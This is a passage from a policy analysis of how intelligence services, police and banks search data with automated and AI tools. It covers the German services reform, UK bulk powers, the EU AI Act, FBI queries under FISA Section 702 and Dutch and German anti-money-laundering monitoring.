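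The government justifies the reform mainly by threats from Russia, China and Iran, citing plans to attack German arms executives and a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. It also wants to depend less on its allies, because police have prevented several terrorist attacks in recent years only after a foreign service, such as an American one, supplied the decisive tip. This is a serious argument for giving German services better tools, but a foreign tip does not show which power the German services lacked, or that AI would have found the same plot. The government had to reform one part of the law because the constitutional court had given the BND until the end of 2026 to repair its rules on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries.

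The reform is generous to the services on at least two of the five points that matter for machine search (data, grounds, self-learning systems, approval and storage). The draft that the cabinet approved in August extended storage periods and allowed the services to train AI on data they had collected, according to DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026). GFF told DW that such powers lacked clear limits and would affect countless innocent people. The Bundestag amended the draft before passing it but kept AI analysis.

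In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, the legal scholars Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue that the drafters treated the urgency of the security situation as a kind of magic formula that freed them from many established requirements for responsible state decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the reform restrains the two services differently, since the domestic one deserves stronger control. Their objection seems right, because a model run by the BfV, the domestic service, would mostly score people who live and vote in Germany.

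The draft moved oversight of both services to the Independent Control Council, which already oversaw the BND, and took most of it away from the federal data protection commissioner. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said in the first parliamentary debate that this strengthens control (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). GFF expects it to weaken control. A single body can follow a message from interception to the analyst's report, whereas two bodies might each see only half of the process. But the commissioner has long experience with databases and also supervises the federal police, and some of that knowledge is lost in the move. Clara Bünger of the Left Party adds that the services will no longer have to inform many of the people they watch. The council will therefore have to find most mistakes itself.

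### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can issue a bulk interception warrant only to the intelligence services, and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect. Before this "double lock", a minister decided alone, a system the European Court of Human Rights later criticised. The judge reviews whether the minister could properly find the warrant necessary and proportionate, but does not make the decision afresh. The warrant's main purpose must be to obtain communications of people outside the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man), and at least one of its grounds must be national security.

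The warrant also lists the operational purposes for which analysts may select material. To read the content of messages from someone they know to be in Britain, they generally need a further warrant for that person. They don't need one to study metadata, such as whom that person contacts. The safeguards are written for analysts who select material to examine, and the Act has no special rules for a model that first scores every message in the stream, or for the resulting scores.

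British police forces cannot get bulk warrants. In the EncroChat case, the National Crime Agency relied on a targeted warrant to interfere with equipment, which also needs a judge's approval. That one warrant covered the network's British users as a group. A law can therefore reserve bulk collection for intelligence services and still let police obtain thousands of people's messages at once.

In 2024 the UK Parliament added a lighter regime for bulk personal datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, typically news archives, academic papers and public records. The services wanted such material partly to train machine-learning models, and considered a minister's warrant excessive for datasets that any company could download. Anderson, who had examined the bulk powers in 2016, reviewed the Act in 2023 and supported a lighter regime. This regime seems reasonable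 for a dataset such as an encyclopedia.

It is harder to decide what else qualifies. The services must consider factors including whether people made the data public themselves and how widely known it already is. Somebody could argue that a hacked customer database qualifies once thousands of strangers have downloaded it, even though the customers never agreed to its release. The head of the service, rather than a minister, now authorises these datasets. A judge normally approves each authorisation, but can also approve a whole category in advance, and the service can then add datasets in that category without asking the judge again.

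The table compares the British regimes with the federal bill and the 2023 interim rules for Hesse. It omits Hesse's present law because so much of that law depends on the police's own rules.

| | Interim rules for Hesse, 2023 | Federal bill for the BKA, 2026 | UK bulk interception, 2016 | UK low-privacy datasets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Police files without intercepted messages or phone records | All data the BKA may access, including intercepted messages, within purpose limits | Mainly communications of people abroad | Datasets in which people expect little privacy |
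| Grounds | A particularly serious crime, with similar ones likely to follow | A suspected or expected crime from the phone-tapping list | National security, alone or with related grounds | Any function of the service, if necessary and proportionate |
| Self-learning systems | Special safeguards, under the judgment | Allowed, and trainable on police data | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Approval | Officers, with written reasons | A senior or legally qualified official of the force | A minister, then a judge | The head of the service, then a judge, sometimes only for a category |
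| Storage | No specific limit | No date for deleting merged data | Until the grounds for keeping it end | 12 months, renewable |

The German bill sets stricter grounds for an analysis than British law, because it requires facts about a crime, but British law is stricter about who must approve the analysis. A law combining both requirements would be stricter than either, but would still contain little about how the software works.

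### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, fills part of that gap for the member states. It sorts AI systems by risk, and its high-risk category includes tools that police use to judge how reliable evidence is, to assess whether someone might offend or become a victim, or to profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates a person, for example their behaviour, location or reliability. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* ("The new DNA of police law"), concludes that police analysis tools regularly fall into this category.

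Link analysis that uses AI to assess Rico's role in a gang would almost certainly be high-risk. A plain keyword search would not count as AI. The threat model in Section 2 is a harder case because it scores messages rather than people. The Act lets a supplier treat a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. A supplier could argue that sorting messages is only preparation. I would not accept this once the score appears beside the sender's name, because the police are then using it to decide whom to look at.

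High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, and public authorities must assess their effect on fundamental rights before using them. The EDPS had asked Europol for many of these measures in 2021. In an emergency that threatens lives, police may start using a system before it has passed the required checks, as long as they seek permission without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop and discard the results. A police force with a new model for detecting threats and another set of messages like EncroChat's could use this exception, which seems reasonable, although discarding the results would not undo warnings already given to victims.

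The EU's AI Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police could not use such software to rate Rico as a future murderer based only on his age, his neighbourhood and the people he phones. But they may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as his number appearing in a message about a killing. The word "solely" makes the ban narrow, because police can often find one such fact. The ban also does not cover predictions about places.

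Most high-risk systems that public bodies use must appear in a public EU database. Police systems go into a non-public section that contains fewer details and that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Keeping a tool's search terms secret makes sense, but the Dutch Algorithm Register already publishes the names and makers of several police tools.

The largest exemption in the EU's AI Act covers systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. AI analysis by the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, will therefore mostly fall outside the Act, and police software could too if a force used it only for those purposes. If the same system also serves ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. Under the Act's preamble, financial intelligence units also do not count as law enforcement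 when they analyse reports under money-laundering law as an administrative task.

The ban on predicting crime has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were not ready, and in 2026 the Parliament and the Council settled on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Public authorities already using such systems by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. Hesse's police bought Gotham in 2017, so if they renew the licence and the design stays much the same, they could use it for thirteen years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

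## What happens in the United States when the state searches messages it already holds?

In the United States, the argument about searching stored messages centres on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI then searches the collected messages for information about Americans. The section expired on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027.

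### How an American's message gets into the database

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven federal judges work mostly in secret, what kinds of intelligence they want to collect. They also submit rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The court can approve the package for up to a year, but analysts choose the individual targets. Each target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and likely to have foreign intelligence. The analysts enter the target's selectors, such as email addresses or phone numbers, and American phone and internet companies must hand over the messages.

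The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). If a target writes to a cousin in Ohio, the agencies also get the cousin's replies. They call this *incidental collection*. They could not have targeted the cousin under that law, but they can query the database for the cousin's name or phone number, which critics call a backdoor search.

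Four agencies hold such data, and each may search only its own copy. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3% of the total in 2025, or roughly 10,600 people. To run a query, an agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving anything else unnecessarily.

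Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes. Congress then banned searches solely for that purpose, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet disclosure duties in court cases. But the same law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In April 2025 the surveillance court allowed the NSA and CIA to collect intelligence on the drug trade, after rejecting an earlier version. The government defends this power mainly by pointing to terrorism and hostile states, but it now also covers much of what European police looked for in the EncroChat messages.

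### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

The fullest account of the FBI's searches is the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). From about 2016, the department's auditors found more and more improper queries. Many came from "batch jobs", which let an agent search a long list of names with one justification. In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's query rules, as agents applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

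In 2020 and 2021 the auditors reported further improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Part of the cause was the design of the FBI's systems, which included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out. Some agents therefore searched Americans' messages without knowing it. The FBI had chosen this default so that agents would not miss a threat. Agents could also justify a query by picking a reason from a drop-down menu, much as GCHQ's analysts did in the case that Britain lost in Strasbourg. The surveillance court doubted that the menu produced a real statement of facts.

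In June and August 2021 the FBI changed the default in its two main systems so that agents had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs, and that autumn it replaced the menu with a box where agents typed an explanation. In the table, each year runs from December to November. The 2021 figure comes from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and the 2022 figure from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. ODNI published the rest.

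| Year | FBI query terms about Americans | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Agents must opt in to Section 702 data; lawyers approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, lawyers approve every query about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI disables a filter tool that had escaped these rules |

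The number of queries fell by 96% in the first full year after the FBI changed the default. The change probably explains much of that fall, though the new checks on batches of queries started at the same time. The 90% drop in 2024 coincided with the lawyers' approval, but queries had already been falling for years.

The figures are a rough measure of how many Americans the FBI searched for. One person may account for ten search terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If a batch of queries covers one American and 49 foreigners, the FBI counts all 50 as queries about Americans.

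Only 28% of the 2025 queries returned any Section 702 data. ODNI argues that an empty result is also useful, since it can clear someone who shares a terrorist's name. At least 786 of the year's search terms were meant mainly to protect the person searched for, and at least 3,934 concerned someone under FBI investigation.

Some officials think the number of searches has fallen too far. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that agents might be avoiding searches they ought to run, and some blamed "audit fatigue". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which still considers these queries valuable, has raised the same concern, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

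### What the 98.6% leaves out

The Justice Department's auditors reviewed 9,089 queries that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans in the year after RISAA passed. They found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Later official figures are 98.5% and 98.9%. Of the 127 violations, 68 failed the legal standard for a query, but 37 of those were typing errors and only 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search. Most of the other 59 lacked a lawyer's approval. Compliance was much worse in the years when the FBI searched for campaign donors.

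But the inspector general relied on the auditors' judgements without checking any queries independently. The rate also covers only queries that agents labelled correctly. In samples of queries labelled as concerning foreigners, auditors found that 66, or 0.6%, were really about Americans. More than half of these came from one agent using outdated guidance.

A larger gap came from a filter that let agents viewing a foreign target's messages choose a name from a list of the target's contacts and see only that person's messages. The FBI did not count this as a query. According to *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a critical analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024 and took months to decide that it did run queries. The FBI disabled it in early 2025. The department told the surveillance court that it lacked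 the historical data to check whether those searches were lawful.

Nobody can therefore calculate the true compliance rate. If agents had used the filter on Americans 5,000 times that year, and no lawyer had approved any of those searches, compliance would have been about 64%. The real number could be far lower or higher. Filtering a target's messages is probably less intrusive than searching the whole database for a campaign donor, because the agent already has a lawful reason to read the target's messages.

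According to newspaper reports of a classified court opinion from March 2026, the FBI has been using another filter without following the RISAA rules, and the NSA and CIA have similar tools. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites these reports. If they are accurate, the 2025 query figures for all three agencies are too low.

### Does a query need a warrant?

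ODNI stresses that a query collects nothing new and only helps analysts review data that the government already holds lawfully. Europol made much the same argument about its EncroChat models.

The leading case against this view concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists before the government told him that some of its evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, accepted the collection as lawful but held that querying the database for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. It sent the case back to the trial court, which ruled that the FBI's queries had been unconstitutional because agents had neither a warrant nor a valid exception. The judge still refused to exclude the evidence, finding that the agents had acted in good faith.

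The surveillance court asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, including its rules for targeting, storage and searches, and does not require a warrant for each query. It can therefore find that the FBI's practices violate the Fourth Amendment, as it did in 2018, and demand better procedures. The New York rulings do not bind the surveillance court, so it can keep to its own view until the Supreme Court decides the question. The disagreement resembles the one in Section 6 between Strasbourg and Germany's constitutional court.

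The Second Circuit has the better argument. Under Section 702 no judge approves any target, and the government justifies this by saying that it is aiming at foreigners abroad, who generally have no Fourth Amendment rights. This justification does not cover an agent who searches for the name of someone in Ohio. Defenders of the surveillance court's approach can point to ordinary wiretaps, where police who lawfully tap a drug dealer and record his dentist don't need another warrant to listen to the recording again. But a judge approves that kind of tap after finding probable cause.

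### A law that expired while the collection went on

RISAA had renewed Section 702 for only two years, until April 2026. The White House wanted a renewal without changes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), while a bipartisan group of members wanted a warrant requirement. Congress passed short extensions, the last of which ran until 12 June.

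By early June, lawmakers seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who usually support the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the president's choice. Several attempts to extend it failed, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

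The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and under the law's transition rules such approvals stay valid until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court also continues to oversee them. Companies must still hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, said the law's lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible of Congress to accept any avoidable risk.

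The consequences would be much greater after 17 March 2027, when the approval runs out. The government would then generally need an individual court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it obtained 278 orders under FISA's existing probable-cause provisions, covering an estimated 606 targets. It could not cover anywhere near 349,823 targets this way. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Even if collection ended, the databases would still hold the messages already collected, so the question of who may search them would remain.

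Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which improved the prospects for a warrant requirement. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). On 12 November the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders not to attach it. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 20 November Congress had not renewed the law.

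### A judge, an FBI lawyer or an auditor

The House rejected a warrant requirement by a single vote in 2024. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would introduce one, while a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend the law unchanged.

Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that an agency should not judge its own searches. They add that the requirement is more practical now that there are fewer queries, since the government used to object that hundreds of thousands of applications would overwhelm the courts. Under most proposals, the FBI could first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, and would need a warrant only to read the messages. Just Security estimates from government figures that this check would eliminate the need for a warrant in 62% to 98% of cases.

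For the 7,413 terms of 2025, that leaves about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The lower figure would add about half to that year's 278 probable-cause orders, and the upper figure is ten times the number of orders. Courts could probably handle the lower number easily, but the higher one would require more judges and staff. Judges outside the surveillance court could take some of the work.

Opponents of a warrant requirement also worry about delay, and about cases where the FBI has good reason to search but lacks probable cause. If a foreign hacker has targeted an Ohio hospital, an agent may want to search for the hospital's email address to find out what the hacker took. The hospital has done nothing wrong, so a judge could not find probable cause against it. This objection is strong, but an exception for searches about victims, with their consent or in an emergency, would answer most of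 it. The reformers' proposals already include some security exceptions.

Approval by FBI lawyers is faster, and compliance improved after the FBI introduced it, but there is little evidence that the lawyers act as a real check. For searches on politicians and journalists, agents also need approval from the FBI's deputy director. In one case an agent marked seven searches as concerning the media, and the lawyer approved them without reminding the agent to ask the deputy director. Paul Abbate, who was deputy director until January 2025, said he had rejected several requests, and another witness remembered two or three. The FBI keeps no record of the requests it refuses, so nobody can calculate the refusal rate.

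The inspector general argues for continued outside reviews because oversight brought the past misuse to light. Reviews take little of agents' time and can find patterns that a lawyer approving requests one at a time would miss, but they happen after someone has read the messages. RISAA's requirement that the Justice Department audit every query about an American was set to end no later than 20 April 2026. The FBI's internal audit office has long been short of staff, and its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the office would lose its independence.

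These measures would work best together, because even with a warrant requirement, someone would have to check that agents had not labelled Americans as foreigners or used a tool that bypassed the court.

### When nobody types a name

FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" Americans' communications from the government's database. This covers a person typing in search terms, but it is unclear whether it covers a machine-learning model that processes every message in the database.

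If the FBI ran a classifier like the Dutch threat model over all its Section 702 messages, the classifier would score the Ohio cousin's emails along with everyone else's, even though nobody had entered the cousin's name. The FBI could argue that it had used no terms, so there was no query to label, justify or count. Critics could reply that showing an agent the highest-scoring messages counts as retrieving them. The dispute over the filter supports the critics to some extent, because the Justice Department eventually accepted that an agent can run a query without typing anything. But an agent using the filter still chose a name from a list, whereas a classifier could select messages using only a score threshold, such as 0.9.

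If the model's pass over stored messages is not a query, it does not need the lawyers' approval, and a warrant requirement for searches that use terms identifying Americans would not cover it either. If it is a query, it would probably be unlawful, because the FBI would have no specific facts about most of the people it covered. The auditors found the same fault in batch jobs that used one justification for a long list of names.

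Congress could avoid both results by defining a search to include any automated process that selects or ranks messages, but requiring approval only before an agent opens a flagged American's messages. Section 6 suggested the same approach for bulk interception.

Plain-language questions fit more easily into the present rules, because an agent who asks a language model "which Americans has this man asked for money?" has used search terms. But the software may turn the question into dozens of searches for names the agent never saw. RISAA requires a lawyer's approval for batch jobs and any "successor tool", which could reasonably include such a system. The lawyer would still have to approve the searches before knowing whose names the software would choose.

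### Data that agencies buy

The rules on queries apply only to messages that the government collected under Section 702. Agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, and run any software on it that their own policies allow. In January 2024 Wyden published letters in which the NSA confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic without a warrant. These records can show, for example, that someone visited a suicide helpline's website.

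In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict purchases of Americans' data from brokers, but the Senate did not. Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute, one of the groups campaigning against renewing Section 702 in the defence bill, said in November 2026 that it would be "incomprehensible" to renew it without both a warrant requirement and a ban on such purchases.

Agencies argue that anyone can buy this data, including foreign governments, and that a ban would handicap only American agencies. That is a reasonable argument for buying records about foreigners, but a weaker one for buying records about Americans, because a foreign government, unlike their own, cannot arrest them. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on Google location history did not settle whether police also carry out a search when they buy similar data from a willing seller.

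### Limits in the AI suppliers' contracts

Some AI companies have tried to restrict domestic surveillance through their contracts. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which includes the NSA, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted foreign intelligence work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI because the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, which a model can combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

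The department said it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and that a supplier should not decide how the government lawfully uses its products. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

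OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. After public criticism, it announced added terms that bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers.

The department has a point that elected officials, not companies, should set the limits on surveillance. But Congress has not limited the use of machines to combine purchased data, and until it does, a contract may be the only restriction. Contracts are a weak restriction because the parties can change them without a public vote, and the supplier may not see how an agency uses a model on a classified network. A ban on domestic surveillance in the contract might not cover a search for the Ohio cousin in Section 702 data, since the government classes such searches as foreign intelligence.

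## How does the search for financial crime differ?

Police usually need a judge's approval to intercept a suspect's messages, but banks carry out the first search for criminal money without a warrant. European law requires them to monitor all their customers' payments and report suspicious ones to the state. The CJEU let France order comparable screening of phone and internet traffic only during a serious threat to national security, whereas banks screen constantly and for ordinary crime. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the records a bank keeps about its customers.

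The usual justification for searching payments is that criminals need banks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026) cites estimates that criminals launder between €15 billion and €20 billion a year in that country, and calls bank accounts key to the process. Banks also have to process payments anyway. But payments can reveal a person's ties to a clinic, a mosque or a trade union as clearly as a list of phone calls can.

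### From an alert to a police file

Suppose Rico, the mechanic in Section 2's invented network, deposits €9,000 in cash in his garage's account every Monday. The bank's software raises an alert because the deposits break a fixed rule or because a machine-learning model gives them a high score. An employee asks Rico for invoices, then closes the alert or files a report with the financial intelligence unit (FIU).

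The audit's full report describes what happens next in the Netherlands (Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, "Major consequences, unknown returns"). The report on Rico enters a secret database and stays there for five years. Software continually compares the database with police lists of people under investigation. If Rico is on a list, the FIU declares his deposits suspicious almost automatically and passes them on. Otherwise, the report on him has to turn up in a search on one of the FIU's priority topics, and an analyst has to choose it. The analyst then checks tax, property and police records, and a colleague reviews the conclusion.

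The detective who has read Vos's message that Rico has the garage may now receive a file about Rico's cash. The message and the file each make the other look more incriminating, even if the garage just has customers who pay in cash. And if the match with the police list triggered the file, the label "suspicious" means only that the police already suspected Rico.

### How many reports lead anywhere

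Companies reported 3,055,362 unusual transactions to the Dutch FIU in 2025, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). About 60% were reported only because they met a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, and about half had no direct link to the Netherlands, because Dutch payment companies also serve foreign shops. The FIU declared 92,043 transactions suspicious that year, equal to 3% of the number reported, compared with 14% in 2020.

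Four in five of the resulting files concerned people the police were already investigating. FIU-the Netherlands says these files often reveal bank accounts or business partners unknown to the police. Its own investigations produced only 2,537 files, but these contained 41% of the suspicious transactions.

In Germany, reports of suspected money laundering rose by 41% in 2025 to 374,693, according to *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* (Boffa, 2026). The FIU sent 67,024 analyses to prosecutors and police, who took measures under criminal procedure law in 1,669 cases, according to Genossenschaftsverband Bayern's *Umgang mit Geldwäscheverdachtsmeldungen* (2026) ("Handling money-laundering reports"). That is about one case for every 225 reports. The ratio probably makes the system look worse than it is, because one case can draw on many reports and the association represents cooperative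 banks that want to file fewer of them.

Britain received 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2024–25, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. The evidence of benefit is better there. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* found that SARs helped to deny criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, 36% of all assets denied. But for the same year it gives a figure of £272.6 million for just one type of SAR, in which a company asks for consent to go ahead with a transaction. One type can't account for more than the total, so the two figures must have been calculated differently.

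None of these figures is a false alarm rate. The Dutch FIU does not record which reports its staff have looked at, so the 97% it did not declare suspicious include innocent payments, missed crimes and reports that nobody opened. Eight Dutch banks had the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering in 2024, while the FIU had 114 at the end of 2025. More reports from the banks will not help much if the FIU has so few people to read them.

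### What learned models change

HSBC and Google said in 2023 that a learned model found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the bank's earlier system, with about 60% fewer alerts. Fewer alerts would spare many customers an investigation. But Google was selling the product, and bank staff judged what counted as suspicious, so the activity found may not have been criminal.

Researchers from MIT, IBM and the analytics company Elliptic ran a more open test in 2019. They used about 200,000 bitcoin transactions, of which Elliptic had linked some 4,500 to illegal activity. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, found 67% of the illegal transactions in the test period, and about 96% of those it flagged were illegal. After a large dark-web market closed, criminals' payment patterns changed and every model did badly. The researchers scored the models only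 on transactions labelled legal or illegal, and about a tenth of these were illegal. Crime is far rarer in ordinary bank payments, so precision would be lower there (see Section 3 on base rates).

A bank also seldom learns which of its customers were criminals. It can train a model on the alerts that its staff reported, but the model then reproduces the staff's habits. The Dutch auditors scored the quality of 647 reports from five large banks on a scale of one to six. The banks' averages ranged from 2.7 to 4.9, and some reports were stock text that did not explain the suspicion. The FIU's decisions are not much better as training data, since it may not have read every report that it did not declare suspicious. Banks would need to know what police and prosecutors concluded, at least for a sample of cases.

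### An account closed without explanation

Most false alerts don't affect the customer, because an employee closes them. Others lead to repeated questions, a frozen payment or a closed account. In Germany a report usually blocks the customer's account for three days, according to Genossenschaftsverband Bayern. That is long enough for a small company to miss its payroll. The bank often can't explain, because anti-money-laundering law forbids it to tell customers that it has reported them.

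The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026) found that some religious institutions and politically exposed persons (mainly former politicians and judges in this audit) could not open a bank account, lost one or could not send money abroad. Banks asked mosques about the source of their money even when no cash or foreign transfer was involved. The Catholic and Protestant churches the auditors interviewed did not report this. Of the reports examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far more than their share of the population.

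The auditors called this a possible sign of discrimination but could not explain it. One possible explanation is that labour migrants are exploited more often, since a report can concern a victim's account. But a model trained on these reports would probably treat similar customers as risky, whatever the reason for the reports.

Banks have much more to fear from missing a launderer than from annoying an innocent customer. Dutch banks paid large settlements in 2018 and 2021. The central bank, which supervises them, told the auditors that its strictness might have contributed to excessive checks. The auditors read 31 of the central bank's investigations and assessments from 2020 to 2024, and only one mentioned unnecessary checks.

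The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, lets banks use automated systems, including AI, but requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. This exception protects investigations but denies an explanation to many of the customers who most need one. The human reviewer also works for a bank that risks a fine for keeping a customer it should have dropped. Supervisors could partly correct these problems by checking a sample of closed accounts as carefully as they check cases where a bank missed money laundering.

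### Pooling payments between banks

A launderer can split money between banks so that no single bank notices. A company might pay €30,000 in cash into each of three banks and send it all to the same foreign account. In 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to catch such patterns. The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

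The banks sent encrypted data to TMNL, which looked for unusual patterns involving corporate accounts. Each bank received alerts only about its own customers and decided for itself whether to report them, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. Siegers, TMNL's chief executive, argues in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* that machine learning on pooled data can find what individual banks miss.

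Privacy authorities objected that this put huge numbers of innocent customers under joint surveillance. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on bills, and the data-protection authority found that a bill to let banks share such data lacked safeguards, according to IAPP's *Amendment to Dutch money laundering bill features further restrictions on data sharing*. The government then limited the types of data that banks could share. The separation between banks protected customers, because a shared list of suspects could make someone lose every account at once. But it did not protect people whose payments were pooled only because they used one of the five banks.

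EU law then ended the scheme in its original form. The finance minister told parliament that TMNL did not meet the new rules, and in July 2024 the banks decided to wind it down (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a professor of anti-money-laundering law, points out in Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* ("What a new European law means for Dutch banks' pioneering approach to money laundering") that the 2024 regulation does not end all cooperation. Banks may still form partnerships to share information, but only about certain groups of customers, mainly higher-risk ones. They must notify their supervisors before they start, and may share results produced by AI only if people have adequately overseen the process. A bank must assess a partner's information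 before acting on it against a customer.

They do remove much of TMNL's purpose, which was to find networks whose members look harmless at each individual bank. That loss seems justified while the benefits of the existing system remain so uncertain. In the Fintell Alliance, analysts from six Dutch banks already work beside FIU staff on particular schemes. In 2025 the alliance produced findings on VAT fraud and on terrorist financing through wholesalers without jointly monitoring every corporate customer.

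### Payment messages and terrorism

The US Treasury has searched a much larger pool since shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It orders SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data in bulk. A message typically gives the sender, the recipient, their banks and the amount. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept a copy of all its messages in the United States. SWIFT then moved part of its storage to Europe, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU. The European Parliament rejected the first version, and a revised one took effect in August 2010.

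Under the procedure described in the European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022), the Treasury must keep each request for data as narrow as possible, and Europol takes two days on average to check it. Before running a search, an analyst must enter information linking it to terrorism. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the Commission can watch searches live and block them. The Treasury deletes the data after five years. The agreement also forbids data mining and automated profiling, so analysts have to start from a known lead and can't use a model to find people who look like terrorists.

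Analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021. The overseers checked them all, questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. This check is stronger than the one on the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, because the overseers do not work for the agency that wants the results. The Commission's team examined 20 searches itself and found no violations.

Europol approves the requests but also receives almost half of the leads that the searches produce, which gives it an interest in the outcome. An EU data-protection body with security-cleared staff could do the same check without that interest. The Treasury keeps the volume of data secret, arguing that terrorists could use the figure to work out which messages to avoid.

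European authorities made 508 requests and received 47,845 leads in 262 responses, an average of about 180 each. The Commission credits the programme with filling gaps in several terrorism investigations. But American officials often do not hear whether a lead was useful, so the number of leads does not show how many helped.

### Traders' calls and chats

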